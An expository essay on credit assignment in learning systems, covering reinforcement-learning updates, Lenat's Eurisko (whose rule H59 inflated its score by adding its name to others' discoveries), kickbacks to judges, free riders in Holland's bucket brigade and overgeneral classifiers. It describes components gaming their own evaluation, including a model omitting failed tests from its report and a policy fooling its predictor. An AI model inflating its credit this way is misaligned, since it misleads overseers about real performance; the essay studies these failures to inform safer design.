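# Credit assignment when components can influence their own evaluation

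## What credit assignment is and how a component can affect its own score

Credit assignment is the problem of turning feedback on a whole system's performance into changes to its individual parts. A chess program that loses after forty or so moves learns only that it lost, though most of those moves may have been sound. Similarly, a company's bad quarter doesn't show which departments were responsible. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the question to Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 asked how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. The survey finds that researchers have since broadly agreed on what credit means in words, but have given little discussion to how to define it mathematically. It also distinguishes the problems of assigning credit to earlier actions in a sequence,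 to individual parameters of a neural network and to separate agents in a team.

In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), the AI theorist Abram Demski defines credit assignment broadly enough to cover all of them. A learner has a task and a strategy for doing it, which is made up of interacting pieces such as rules, people or the units of a network. The learner gets feedback about how well things are going, such as money or a reward signal, and uses it to adjust the strategy. On this definition, elections, salaries and courts of law all do some credit assignment, as Demski intends.

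A component is any part that receives its own credit, and its evaluator is whatever sets that credit. In chess, the evaluator is outside the player, because the rules decide who won and no move changes the rules. Many learning systems, however, produce part of their feedback internally, using machinery that the components can affect. A component's credit can then rise while its work stays the same. Credit inflation is a rise in credit that the component's contribution to real performance does not explain.

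### Scoring each rule or the whole set

An old dispute over classifier systems shows why a designer might score components separately. Classifier systems are programs made of many small if-then rules, and John Holland began work on them in the 1970s. In his version, later known as the Michigan style, each rule earns its own credit, which affects how often it acts. The rival Pittsburgh style scored only complete rule sets. Demski compares Michigan systems to a firm that promotes good staff and fires bad ones, and Pittsburgh systems to consumers who choose between firms.

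Pittsburgh systems use a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on evolution. It keeps a population of rule sets, scores each one, copies the high scorers with small random changes and discards the rest. Because only whole sets are scored, a rule cannot gain credit at the expense of the others in its set. A useless rule can survive in a good set, but it gets no extra credit for being there. If one set of fifty rules beats another, however, the algorithm cannot tell which rules were responsible, and it needs complete trials of every set before it can change anything. Michigan systems can learn in the middle of a task, but they need some way to divide the reward among rules. In Holland's early method, the bucket brigade, rules passed credit back to the rules that had activated them, which allowed some rules to collect credit without contributing.

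Demski thinks two inventions made the dispute obsolete. Backpropagation works backwards through a neural network and computes how a small change in each parameter would change the error. This turns one global score into sound local corrections. Q-learning estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation, so it can assign credit while the system is still running.

The trade-off has come back in the training of language models, although the algorithms themselves are obsolete. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), common methods such as GRPO and REINFORCE use the reward for a finished answer to give equal credit to every token, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. This crude approach works tolerably for short answers. But an agent that browses the web or repairs software may take a hundred turns, and one wrong tool call at turn 3 then brings the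 same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it. The survey includes 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, that change how credit reaches individual actions. Assigning credit more finely requires a way to score individual steps, and of 42 papers read closely, 32 proposed mechanisms that respond to the lack of any reliable way to check intermediate steps.

### Rewards, policies and estimates

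Reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and reward, supplies most of the vocabulary. At each step an agent finds itself in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r, which is a number. Its policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the sum of rewards from now on:

Z = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under the current policy. The environment provides rewards, but the learner has to estimate values.

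One way to estimate them is to run to the end many times and average the returns. The other way is bootstrapping, which trains an estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next state and α is a small step size. Suppose the estimate for a state is 5, the reward is 1, the estimate for the next state is 8, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, so the estimate moves from 5 to 5.32. If the 8 was 3 too high, the target is 2.7 too high, and part of that error passes to the earlier state's estimate. With a fixed policy and exact updates, these errors fade because each full pass shrinks the largest one to at most γ times its previous size. Pignatelli and colleagues use this property to show that the estimates approach the true values. The guarantee does not extend to a policy that changes during learning in response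 to approximate estimates.

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to a system's parameters raises its score fastest, and gradient training takes many small steps in that direction. For a policy with parameters θ, the simplest version is

θ ← θ + αZ∇log π(a|s)

which makes the actions just taken more likely, in proportion to the return that followed. Demski likens this to paying a chief executive a fraction of the profits without knowing whether the executive earned them. Bad actions sometimes get rewarded, but over many repetitions those errors cancel. A critic, a learned estimate of future reward, can cut down the noise, and actor-critic learning trains a policy on the critic's estimates.

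### Five routes to a higher score

A component can influence its own credit in at least five ways:

- It can write to the credit record. In a program whose rules may edit the program's own data, a rule that enters its name beside another rule's discovery gets the credit for it.
- It can take a share of a common payment. A rule that always fires just before a useful rule may receive part of the useful rule's earnings, whether or not it helped.
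- It can control which data the evaluator sees. A model that leaves three failed tests out of its report gets a grade for the tests that passed.
- Training can select it for the evaluator's errors. If a judge, meaning a language model that scores answers, overrates long answers, then training on its scores produces long answers.
- It can share parameters with the evaluator. When one network both writes answers and grades them, an update meant to improve the writing also changes the grading.

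A thought experiment in *Reward Is Not Enough* (Byrnes, 2021) combines the last of these with the control of data. It imagines a man called Ned whose whole brain learns by one rule: after something bad happens, adjust every synapse to make it less likely in similar situations. While camping in the outback, Ned wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. The update makes him less keen on camping, as the designer intended. It also makes him less likely to open his eyes at the next scuttling sound, and less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. These last two changes reduce the bad signal without making spiders any less likely to run at him.

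When credit is relative, a component can also gain by making the other components score worse. Suppose a forecaster combines many competing hypotheses, weighting each by its past accuracy, and one hypothesis can affect events by writing messages to a log that people read and act on. Messages that make the world easier to predict help all the hypotheses equally. The hypothesis gains weight if its messages cause events that it predicted and its rivals did not, but the forecaster as a whole becomes less accurate.

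A component can affect its own score without planning to. Suppose a genetic algorithm copies rules in proportion to their scores, and two rules each earn 10 points per generation for real work, but a bookkeeping flaw gives one of them an extra point. If the two rules start in equal numbers, the one with the extra point will outnumber the other by about 117 to 1 after fifty generations (1.1^50).

Gradient training behaves similarly. If the score is real performance plus inflation, its gradient is the sum of their two gradients, and the update follows that sum. Early in training, real improvements may be easy to find and account for most of the gradient. Once they become hard to find, inflation can account for most of what remains. Backpropagation follows only the paths from parameter to score that the calculation includes, so it does not optimise a side channel that the designer left out.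 By contrast, a policy gradient uses the score actually received, which reflects every path, including those unknown to the designer.

### Inflation, noise and bad goals

Judging whether a component's credit exceeds its contribution requires a definition of contribution. Zhang defines it by comparing two runs that start from the exact situation just before the component acted. One run uses what the component did and the other uses a reference alternative, with everything else about the procedure kept the same. The difference in final reward, averaged over many such pairs, is an unbiased estimate of the component's effect relative to that alternative. A different alternative gives a different number. Zhang therefore treats critics and judges as proxies until someone has calibrated them against a comparison of this kind.

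Ordinary noise makes credit too high on some trials and too low on others, so averaging over n independent trials shrinks the typical error in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging does not reduce inflation, because if a rule receives one undeserved point in every trial, its average is still one point too high.

Noise in the scores causes more trouble when a system selects the highest scorer. If 100 equally good policies are each scored once, with random errors of standard deviation 1, the top score will on average be about 2.5 above that policy's real quality. Scoring the policy again with fresh errors would reveal the overestimate. But if the errors are fixed quirks of the evaluator, the second score will be as high as the first, and more training will move the policies further towards whatever the evaluator overrates.

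Credit inflation differs from a badly chosen goal. A cleaning robot rewarded for each gram of dirt it collects may empty its bin and collect the same dirt again. The scale is accurate, but the designers chose the wrong quantity to reward. If the robot inflates its credit by leaning on the scale, the reading itself is wrong. The first fault calls for a better goal, while the second calls for separation (a design feature that removes or limits a component's influence on its evaluator) or an outside check (a signal of real performance that the component cannot alter). The distinction is somewhat less clear for learned evaluators, since a judge's bias toward long answers could count as either fault. When the judge's score is a proxy for something people could verify, such as whether an answer is correct, it makes more sense to treat the excess as inflation.

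### Demski's case for a protected predictive layer

Demski makes the most general argument for separation in the second half of his essay, a part he calls intuitive and conjectural. He reasons that to learn, a system needs an update, which is a direction of change that is more likely than not an improvement. Prediction supplies one directly. If a forecaster gave rain a 30 per cent chance and it rained, the forecast should have been higher, and nobody has to work out what would have happened otherwise.

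A learner that gets only rewards is not corrected in this way. It does not know which of its actions brought the reward, and it never sees what the other actions would have earned, so it cannot tell whether a reward of 100 was good or poor. In an extreme example from Zhang, a hidden coin decides which of two actions an agent takes, and the reward is always 1. In one world, the first action always gives a reward of 1, and the second does so only when the coin picks it. In another world, the roles are reversed. The records from the two worlds are identical, but switching from the second action to the first changes the average reward by +½ in one and −½ in the other. No method that sees only the text history, the action and the outcome can determine even the sign of this change.

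Demski concludes that learning to act requires corrections from something that already has them. One layer learns to predict, including how much reward to expect. If the expected reward rises after an action, the action was probably good, and a second layer, the policy, learns from that. Demski says the predictive layer has to be "incorruptible", because if the policy's reward also trained the predictor, its predictions would drift towards good news, as happened with Ned's eyesight. Byrnes sees the same division in animals. Low-level sensory processing seems to learn from prediction alone, and the brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the reward signals, seem to do little or no learning.

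The claim that all learned action depends on a protected predictor looks too strong. Demski revised the essay after commenters brought up policy gradients, which need no learned predictor. He grants that they ease the problem, but they make updates much noisier and, he thinks, assume that the same situations keep recurring. He also offers evolution as a counterexample, since reproductive success corrects behaviour directly. However, artificial evolution needs someone to decide what reproduces, and an animal cannot learn within its lifetime from a signal that requires it to die. It is more defensible to claim only that a system that trains its policy on an internal estimate should keep the policy's reward from training that estimate to be optimistic.

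*Dream, Truth, & Good* (Demski, 2025) applies the idea to language models. Demski argues that their training mixes together predicting text, stating truths and behaving well, and he proposes a layer for each. The layer for behaving well would use the truth layer to reason about what is good. The paper is a design sketch and includes no experiments.

Demski himself has two reservations about the split. He finds it inelegant, because the system needs two learning procedures where one ought to do, and it begins to look like two agents, one pursuing accuracy and the other reward. His other reservation is that an agent that broke free of the arrangement would lose the structure that made it an agent. *Embedded Agency*, an essay by Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how the arrangement could fail if the part that chooses actions becomes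 too capable relative to the part that predicts, and tries to fool it. Demski and Garrabrant admit that treating the two parts as separate agents is not very realistic. Byrnes is less troubled. He would not rewire his own senses to maximise reward even if he could, because he wants an accurate picture of the world, but he accepts that the parts of a divided system may end up tricking one another.

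The other reservation is practical and harder to answer. A predictor with limited computing power has to concentrate on what matters, which depends on the system's goals. A strict split keeps that information out, while a looser one lets the policy influence its own evaluator. Demski points to the bucket brigade as a warning of how easily parasites then destroy learning. Byrnes describes a possible partial solution in the brain, where some higher visual areas seem to receive a separate reward for noticing important things, whether good or bad. Such a reward can direct attention without favouring pleasant conclusions, but the policy can still influence the predictor through its data. Even if a predictor learns only from observation, what it observes depends on where the policy goes. When the policy avoids a situation, the predictor's mistakes about that situation stay uncorrected.

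## Eurisko's rule that claimed credit for others' discoveries

Eurisko was a discovery program that Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived in 1976 and later developed. One of its rules gained almost the highest possible score by writing its own name into the credit record.

Eurisko grew out of an earlier program called AM (Automated Mathematician), which started from 115 concepts of set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring them. AM got as far as prime numbers and a version of Goldbach's conjecture, but the share of its new concepts that were any good eventually fell from 62.5 per cent to under 10 per cent, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), which quotes Lenat at length. Lenat decided that heuristics written for sets did not suit the arithmetic that AM had built from sets. Eurisko was meant to fix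 this by experimenting on its own heuristics.

### Units, Worth and creators

Everything in Eurisko was a "unit", a record with named slots, as Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983). Numbers, weapons in a war game and heuristics all took this form. A heuristic's conditions and actions were stored in slots, each holding a few lines of code. The Worth slot held a number from 0 to 1000. The MyCreator slot named the person who first typed the unit in or, if the program had made the unit, the heuristic that created it.

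Some units had two scores. For the energy gun, a weapon in the war game, Worth measured how useful the gun was on a ship, and MyWorth measured how useful the unit representing the gun had been to Eurisko. Its Worth fell from 500 to 100 because simulated battles showed that enough armour made a ship immune to energy guns. Its MyWorth fell only to 400, after Eurisko spent some time looking for analogies with other weapons and found little.

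Eurisko chose a task from its agendas, collected the heuristics that might help, ran them and recorded what happened. Other things being equal, it preferred heuristics with higher Worth. Lenat did not distinguish rules about a subject from rules about rules, so a heuristic could inspect, rate, copy and alter other heuristics.

This sometimes worked as intended. A heuristic called H12 had a good record, so another rule flagged it for generalisation, and a third generalised it by replacing an AND with an OR in one of its conditions. The new version's conditions were met much more often than H12's, but it turned out to be truly relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as one that forbade replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these rules were bound to be too sweeping, so the program gave each one only some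 chance of being followed, tracked the results and eventually kept two.

Lenat's *Starting EURISKO* (1981), a log of a run on 20 March 1981, shows how the program recorded credit. Tasks in the log carry a tag that names the rules to credit for them. The code of one rule, H1, writes H1's own name into the tag of each task it proposes. H1 also sets the task's priority to the average of its own Worth and the Worth of the concept involved. If the concept has a Worth of 300 and the rule 700, the task enters the agenda at 500. If the rule's Worth were 999, the same task would enter at about 650. H1 also uses its own Worth to rate its conjectures, so an undeserved score could spread from a rule to whatever the rule produced.

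Another rule in the log, H2, deleted unproductive creators. It looked up which units deserved credit for recent creations, picked out those whose results had never led to anything, and deleted them if their Worth had dropped to 175 or below. H2 was an ordinary unit with a Worth of 700, and the program could alter it as freely as the rules it evaluated. The program could also alter the Worth scores. In the same run, it copied a unit and changed the copy's Worth from 300 to 26. A log from nine days later, held in SAILDART (1981), an archive of old Stanford files, shows it making a similar change from 305 to 71 and then destroying the copy as indistinguishable from an existing unit. Those edits did no harm, but the program made them with the same machinery that produced new heuristics.

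### How H59 reached 999

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created. Its Worth climbed quickly to 999, and Lenat and colleagues examined it with some excitement but could not see what it was doing that was so valuable. They had to watch it run to find out. The credit moved roughly as follows:

1. Some other rule produced a conjecture, and the program recorded that rule as the discoverer.
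2. The conjecture received a high worth.
3. The high worth triggered H59, which added its own name to the list of discoverers.
4. Eurisko credited the listed discoverers of a valuable conjecture, and H59 was now one of them.
5. H59's Worth rose, which gave it preference over lower-rated rules and more opportunities to add its name.

Lenat reports the trigger, the added name and the final score, but not the formula that turned a discovery into credit for its discoverer. The fourth step is therefore inferred from the outcome and from the general account of how Eurisko rated its units. It is also unclear whether the real discoverer lost credit. H59 took some of it if discoverers shared a fixed amount, but only added to the total if each received the full amount.

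Either way, this is a very pure case of credit inflation. Without H59, the same conjectures would have appeared with the same worth, so the rule contributed nothing. Its record would also have looked better than that of any rule that actually made discoveries, because H59 was credited only on conjectures already judged successful. In Eurisko's mathematical runs, about 200 of 1,000 new concepts proved interesting, so a typical rule that made discoveries produced about four uninteresting concepts for each interesting one.

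Johnson calls H59 a heuristic that had, in effect, learned how to cheat, though the case requires less cunning than "cheat" suggests. Eurisko produced new rules by altering old ones, and those alterations could reach the code that handled names and scores. In the March log, for example, the program made a copy of H1 in which another rule's name replaced H1's own, so the copy rated its conjectures partly by the other rule's Worth. Once a change of this kind happened to put a rule's name on valuable work, the scoring system credited that rule for it.

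### Why the safeguard had to be out of reach

Adding a check to remove the names of rules that contributed nothing would not have reliably solved the problem in Eurisko, because the check would have been code in the same store as the rules. Any rule could have edited it, deleted it or changed the records it consulted, and a rule that disabled it would have gained Worth by doing so. Lenat found this general kind of manipulation "particularly difficult to prevent" because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguards he might add. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

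Lenat describes this separation in one sentence. He doesn't list what the protected code contained or say whether rules like H59 came back in another form.

Letting rules judge other rules created dangers besides inflated credit. During what Lenat calls an ill-advised experiment, Eurisko produced a heuristic stating that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. By luck, according to Lenat, this heuristic was among the first that Eurisko eliminated on that advice, which solved the problem.

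Eurisko did have one source of feedback that no rule could edit. In 1981 Lenat entered a fleet Eurisko had designed in a national tournament for Traveller, a science-fiction war game with some 200 pages of rules. The fleet won, and a new one won again in 1982 under revised rules. Many of its advantages were loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which left enough crew after the first hit. The tournament used the same rules, so the trick really did help to win battles and was not credit inflation. But victory tested only the fleet as a whole, so a rule like H59 could still have ranked near the top in a winning system.

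### Miller and Drexler's objection to frozen judges

Miller and Drexler (1988), who were interested in building software that evolves, gave the fullest criticism of Lenat's remedy. *Comparative Ecology* treated Eurisko as an ecosystem in which heuristics compete for processing time, and compared it with biology and markets. They asked which strategies in each system could resist invasion by others once they were common, and concluded that in Eurisko these were heuristics that reward themselves. They described H59 as a parasite, meaning that it consumed resources and returned nothing of value.

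On their account, a frozen level can solve the problem of parasites only if it contains every part that assigns value. If a designer protects the code that records which rule made each discovery, but leaves the heuristics that rate discoveries open to change, H59's trick no longer works. A rule can still gain value, however, by altering a rating heuristic to favour the rule's products, or by creating a new one that does. Freezing the rating heuristics as well prevents this, but then a major part of the system can never improve on its initial design or adapt to changes in the rest. This gives up much of what Lenat had sought in moving from AM to Eurisko. AM's higher-level heuristics evaluated and altered the others without evolving themselves, and Eurisko was supposed to let the higher-level heuristics improve too.

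How much a designer loses by freezing part of a program depends on how useful the program's own changes to that part would have been, and the results in Lenat's paper are mixed. He had originally wanted Eurisko to rewrite its own control code, but every attempt led to bugs. When the program edited its Lisp functions to use a faster test of equality, it made occasional improvements and many errors. Freezing that sort of code would have lost little. Freezing the heuristics would have lost more, because the mathematical runs yielded 11 valuable new ones, and the lesson about AND and OR came from rules working on rules. A designer who froze all judgement would have given up some gains, although they were few for 500 hours of running.

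Miller and Drexler also argued that forbidding direct self-reward would not be enough. A heuristic that consistently gets high ratings from a particular judge benefits from sending some of its resources back to that judge. They called this a "kickback". Unlike an ordinary bribe, it goes to a judge that already rates the heuristic highly, and its purpose is to give that judge more influence over the system.

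Suppose two judges have equal influence, and one rates a heuristic 900 while the other rates it 300, so its overall score is 600. The heuristic then starts listing the favourable judge as a co-creator of its successful products. This raises that judge's Worth, and its share of the influence grows from a half to three quarters. The heuristic's score rises to 750, although its work is no better and neither judge has changed its rating. A safeguard that looked for rules crediting themselves would miss this, because the heuristic gave credit to the judge.

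Such an arrangement requires no coordination, because selection will spread any heuristic that happens to pass credit to heuristics that rate it highly. Miller and Drexler therefore expected groups of mutually rewarding heuristics to arise spontaneously. Their preferred remedy was to pay heuristics in a currency that they could pass on but not create.

Miller and Drexler's kickback argument is a prediction, and neither they nor Lenat report seeing a kickback in Eurisko. Miller and Drexler describe many of their paper's points as hypotheses to be tested by running systems and opening them to outside contributors. But the argument requires only that heuristics can affect a judge's influence and that judges rate heuristics differently. Eurisko appears to have met both conditions, at least before Lenat added the protected level, since its judges were heuristics with a Worth of their own.

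Fully frozen judges would block kickbacks, provided that their relative influence was frozen too. But freezing would not correct a judge's mistakes, and rules could still gain credit from those mistakes without changing any protected code.

### Lenat as the outside selector

Miller and Drexler also pointed out that the protected heuristics still evolved, which complicates both Lenat's solution and their own criticism of it. The program could not change these heuristics, but Lenat varied them himself between runs and kept the versions whose behaviour he preferred. He also gave more computing power to the copies of Eurisko that looked most promising.

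Lenat's description of the Traveller work supports this. He let the program run overnight and went through the results each morning, removing heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he "understood and liked". He credited the tournament win about 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko, and said that neither could have won alone.

Lenat was outside the program, where no heuristic could modify him, so his review separated the evaluator from the rules being evaluated more strongly than any protected code could. But he was an imperfect evaluator, because a programmer can understand and like a rule that doesn't improve the results. H59 was also easy to notice because it had a score of 999 out of 1000 and did no visible work. He would have had much less reason to examine a useful rule with 100 undeserved points.

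### One report and some recovered files

The evidence for this is thin. Lenat describes H59 in a single paragraph, without listing the rule, giving a date or counting how often it put its name on other rules' discoveries. He was also removing bad heuristics by hand and did not compare runs with and without the protected level, so his paper does not show how much the protection achieved.

Later accounts add little independent support for Lenat's, since Johnson drew on Lenat's writings and interviews, and Miller and Drexler drew on his reports. The accounts agree on the mechanism but differ on what H59 claimed credit for. Lenat wrote that it was conjectures, Johnson that it was concepts, and Miller and Drexler that it was heuristics. Johnson also describes rules that did little except trigger themselves, which trapped the program in an infinite loop. According to Miller and Drexler, Lenat reported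 that Eurisko consistently found ways into loops when left to run for long periods. They say only that he "limited" the problem through protected code and hand-tuning.

For decades nobody could check any of this against the program, because Lenat said he had kept no copy. In November 2023, the programmer White_Flame found Lenat's old files in the SAILDART archive, where they had been password-protected until his death. White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* notes how few eyewitnesses there had been to the programs' grand claims, and reports that another user soon had Eurisko running "with almost no changes". That user's release, seveno4's *EURISKO*, includes instructions for loading and starting the program under a revived version of its original Lisp system. Neither page mentions H59 or the protected level.

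The recovered logs confirm the conditions that made H59 possible: credit tags, editable scores, and evaluation by ordinary rules. The logs probably predate the episode. The rules in the log of 20 March 1981 go up only to H12, and Lenat added H61, H62 and H63 by hand for the Traveller work that summer. If he numbered rules in order, H59 appeared between March and that work. He also ran the fleet-design work on Xerox workstations, while the recovered files come from Stanford's computers, so the version that now runs may not be the one in which H59 arose.

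## Free riders in Holland's bucket brigade

H59 inflated its credit by editing a record, which Eurisko allowed every rule to do. In John Holland's classifier systems, a fixed procedure called the bucket brigade updated all the scores, and no rule could change the procedure or write to a score directly. Rules that contributed nothing could still build up credit, because the bucket brigade gave credit to whichever rules were active at the right moment.

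Holland proposed classifier systems in 1976, and he and Judith Reitman presented the first working one in 1978. It scored each rule by the reward the rule predicted, and sharply cut the score of any rule that predicted too much. In 1980 Holland switched to a scheme modelled on trade, in which a rule gives up part of its score for the chance to act. Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, calls this perhaps the most significant change between the two designs, because it seems to have relaxed the pressure on rules to behave consistently.

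### Messages, bids and breeding

In Holland's standard design each rule has a condition and an action, both written as strings of 0, 1 and #. In a condition, # means "don't care", so 1#1 matches both 101 and 111. Rules can activate one another through a message list, a small workspace that all of them share. One cycle runs as follows:

1. The system puts a binary description of the environment on the message list.
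2. It finds every rule whose condition matches a message on the list.
3. The matching rules bid, and a lottery weighted by the size of the bids picks the winners. One winner sets the system's outward action, and the winners post messages that can activate other rules in the next cycle.
4. The winners' bids go into a "bucket", which the winners of the previous cycle share equally.
5. If the environment gives a reward, the system pays it to the rule behind the latest action.

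A rule's bid is a small constant times its strength times its specificity, the fraction of its condition that isn't #. With a constant of 0.1, a rule with condition 1#1 and strength 600 bids 0.1 × 2/3 × 600 = 40. Strength is the rule's stored estimate of the payoff it brings, and any bid the rule pays is subtracted from it.

A genetic algorithm occasionally breeds new rules from single rules, not whole sets. In *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, Bull and Kovacs describe how it picks two parents with probability proportional to strength, copies them, swaps sections between the copies, and makes random changes. The offspring usually replace weak rules. The aim is a team of different rules that solve the task together, so the algorithm must not let one successful type crowd out the rest.

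### Passing payment back along a chain

Specificity complicates the arithmetic, so suppose that every rule bids the same fraction b of its strength. If a rule has strength S, and the rule that fires next has strength S′, the bucket brigade makes this change:

S ← S − bS + bS′

The last rule before a reward R has nobody to sell to and collects the reward instead:

S ← S − bS + R

Strength stops changing once a rule's income equals its bid. Let rules A, B and C fire in that order, with b = 0.1 and a reward of 100 after C. C settles where 0.1 × S = 100, which is a strength of 1000. It then pays B 100 each time, so B also settles at 1000, and by the same reasoning so does A. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, proves that all the rules in such a chain reach equal strength at equilibrium, whatever its length. (Grefenstette multiplies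 the reward by b as well, so in that version strengths settle at the reward itself, here 100.)

So A receives full credit for a payoff that arrives two steps later, and the system does not need to store a history of which rules fired. Each update involves only neighbouring rules, which suits a system where many rules act in parallel.

The update can be rearranged as S ← S + b[S′ − S]. This is the bootstrapping rule for state values with a step size of b and no discounting, except that the estimate is for a rule instead of a state. Grefenstette noted that it is closely related to Richard Sutton's temporal-difference methods, a family of algorithms that learn from the gap between successive estimates. Grefenstette also saw an advantage in scoring rules instead of states, since most problems have far too many states to keep a number for each. Bull and Kovacs class Holland's 1986 system as a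 form of TD(0), the simplest temporal-difference method, and the bucket brigade's central step is still in use.

Unusually, the strength estimate also determines how much a rule pays, how often it wins and how often it breeds, and these uses can conflict. A rule keeps its strength only if the rules after it bid at least as much, on average, as it does. But a programmer would naturally use a high bid to give an urgent rule priority. If a rule of strength 1500 leads into the chain above, it pays 150 and receives 100 each time, so it gradually loses its priority. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that many programs a person could write in the classifier language are unstable for this reason. The full language can express any computation, but nobody had shown that the stable programs can.

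### Four rules that do nothing

Suppose k more rules win a place every time B does, though they contribute nothing and C would fire without them. C still passes back 100, but the bucket brigade divides it equally among k + 1 rules, so each receives 100/(k + 1) and settles at a strength of 1000/(k + 1). With four such free riders, B's strength falls from 1000 to 200, the same as each free rider's.

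Four-fifths of the credit at B's step has gone to rules that did no work, but the strengths of the other rules in the chain don't show it. C still has a strength of 1000. If all five rules at B's step pay their bids to A, A receives five payments of 20 and stays at 1000 too.

The damage occurs when the genetic algorithm breeds new rules, because it now picks a free rider as a parent four times as often as it picks B. If it picks rules for deletion in inverse proportion to strength, B is also five times as likely to be deleted as before. Selection continues to favour new free riders as well. If rules elsewhere in the system have an average strength of 100, the rules at B's step are stronger than average until ten rules share it. If B is deleted, the chain breaks and every rule in it, including the free riders, loses its source of strength.

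Having C pay only the rules that posted the message it matched would help only a little, because a rule could still qualify by posting a copy of B's message. The scores don't distinguish B from its companions, since all five receive the same income from the same events. To find the useful rule, the system would have to remove one rule at a time and check whether the reward still came, which is the kind of comparison Zhang uses to define a component's contribution.

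Eric Baum, a computer scientist who later built a rival system, attributed the free riding to poorly defined ownership. Baum and Durdanovic observe that many rules in a classifier system are active at once, so none has a clear claim to the reward. Any rule can then gain by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action makes the system perform worse. They call this a tragedy of the commons, after the shared pasture that herders ruin because each gains by adding another cow.

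The comparison is exact when all the active rules share the final reward. Suppose a single rule at the last step earns 100, and each additional rule interferes and reduces the total reward by 20. Two rules share 80 and receive 40 each, three share 60 and receive 20 each, and four share 40 and receive 10 each. If a rule could earn 10 elsewhere, joining remains worthwhile up to the fourth rule. By then the system has lost 60 of its original 100, even though every rule has followed the payment procedure and taken only its allotted share.

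Holland's system was more exposed to free riders in some versions than in others. Bull finds that in Holland's 1985 account, every rule that posted a message shares the external reward, while in the 1986 account, only the rule that produced the output receives it. The change ends sharing only at the last step, and the winning rules at earlier steps still split the bucket.

Baum's remedy was to enforce property rights, so that one component at a time owns the whole situation. An older economic simulation gives some idea of how single ownership affects the bucket brigade. In 1990 Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent gave classifier systems to simulated traders who had to discover the use of money, and QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* rebuilds the experiments. None of the three types of trader produces what it wants to consume, and no two types can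 satisfy each other by a direct swap, so some traders must accept a good only to trade it again. Each type has 72 trading rules and 12 consumption rules. Only the strongest matching rule wins, so it doesn't split its income with other matching rules.

Starting from equal strengths, the traders settled into an equilibrium that economists had derived for fully rational agents, in which the good that was cheapest to store served as money. QuantEcon attributes the convergence to another change, which made strength a running average of receipts instead of a running total. The chains were also short. With QuantEcon's settings, a fully specific trading rule settles at just under half the strength of the consumption rule that passes credit to it, and then passes only 5 per cent of its own strength back to the previous period. That was enough to rank a dozen or so rival rules, but it would not carry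 credit through a long plan.

### Rules that are right in one place and wrong in another

Overgeneral rules are the other main source of misleading strengths, and single ownership does not fix them. A rule is overgeneral if its action suits only some of the states its condition matches, which can happen when the condition has many # symbols. The rule's strength averages what it earns across all these states, but the system uses that one number in each of them.

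Suppose an overgeneral rule earns 1000 in one state and 0 in another, and the two states come up equally often, so it averages 500. A correct rule for the second state earns 200 there every time. The overgeneral rule outbids it there by 500 to 200, reproduces more often, and is less likely to be deleted. If the system picks winners in proportion to strength, the overgeneral rule's strength rises to about 574, because it fires less often in the state where it earns nothing. It still wins there about three times in four, so the system collects an average of about 52 in that state instead of 200.

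Tim Kovacs, who studied these rules in most detail, calls them strong overgenerals and, in *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* (2004), describes them as the "Achilles' heel" of systems that breed rules by strength. The analysis is qualitative and uses an extremely simplified classifier system, but it finds that the problem depends on bias in the rewards, meaning that some correct actions earn more than others. If both correct actions in the example earned 1000, the overgeneral rule would still average 500 and would lose to the correct rule in the second state. It wins only because the reward in one state is more than twice the reward in the other.

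*Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers* gives some indication of which reward functions avoid such rules. In a one-step task, a designer can pay every correct answer the same. This isn't possible in a task with many steps, because the value of each state is what matters, and Kovacs notes that these values are highly biased in any non-trivial sequential task. For example, with a discount factor of 0.71, a state three steps further from the goal is worth 36 per cent as much, which is below the 50 per cent threshold for the overgeneral rule to win.

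A strong overgeneral rule can also inflate the credit of the rules that fire before it. Grefenstette demonstrated this with a small problem that resembles an Othello endgame, in which only one rule fires at a time. Rule R6 matches two positions. In one it wins by a wide margin, worth 1000, and in the other it loses, worth 0. From one of the two starting positions, play reaches a choice between R4, which leads to the position where R6 loses, and R5, which leads to a narrow win worth 300. After 1,000 games, the bucket brigade had given R4 a strength of 644 and R5 a strength of 300, even though R4 never led to any reward. R4's strength came from R6, which had gained it by winning in the other position.

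Grefenstette compared this with a profit-sharing plan, which uses the reward at the end of an episode to update every rule that fired during it. Under that plan, R4's strength fell to 4, and the average reward was 628 out of a possible 650, compared with 526 for the bucket brigade.

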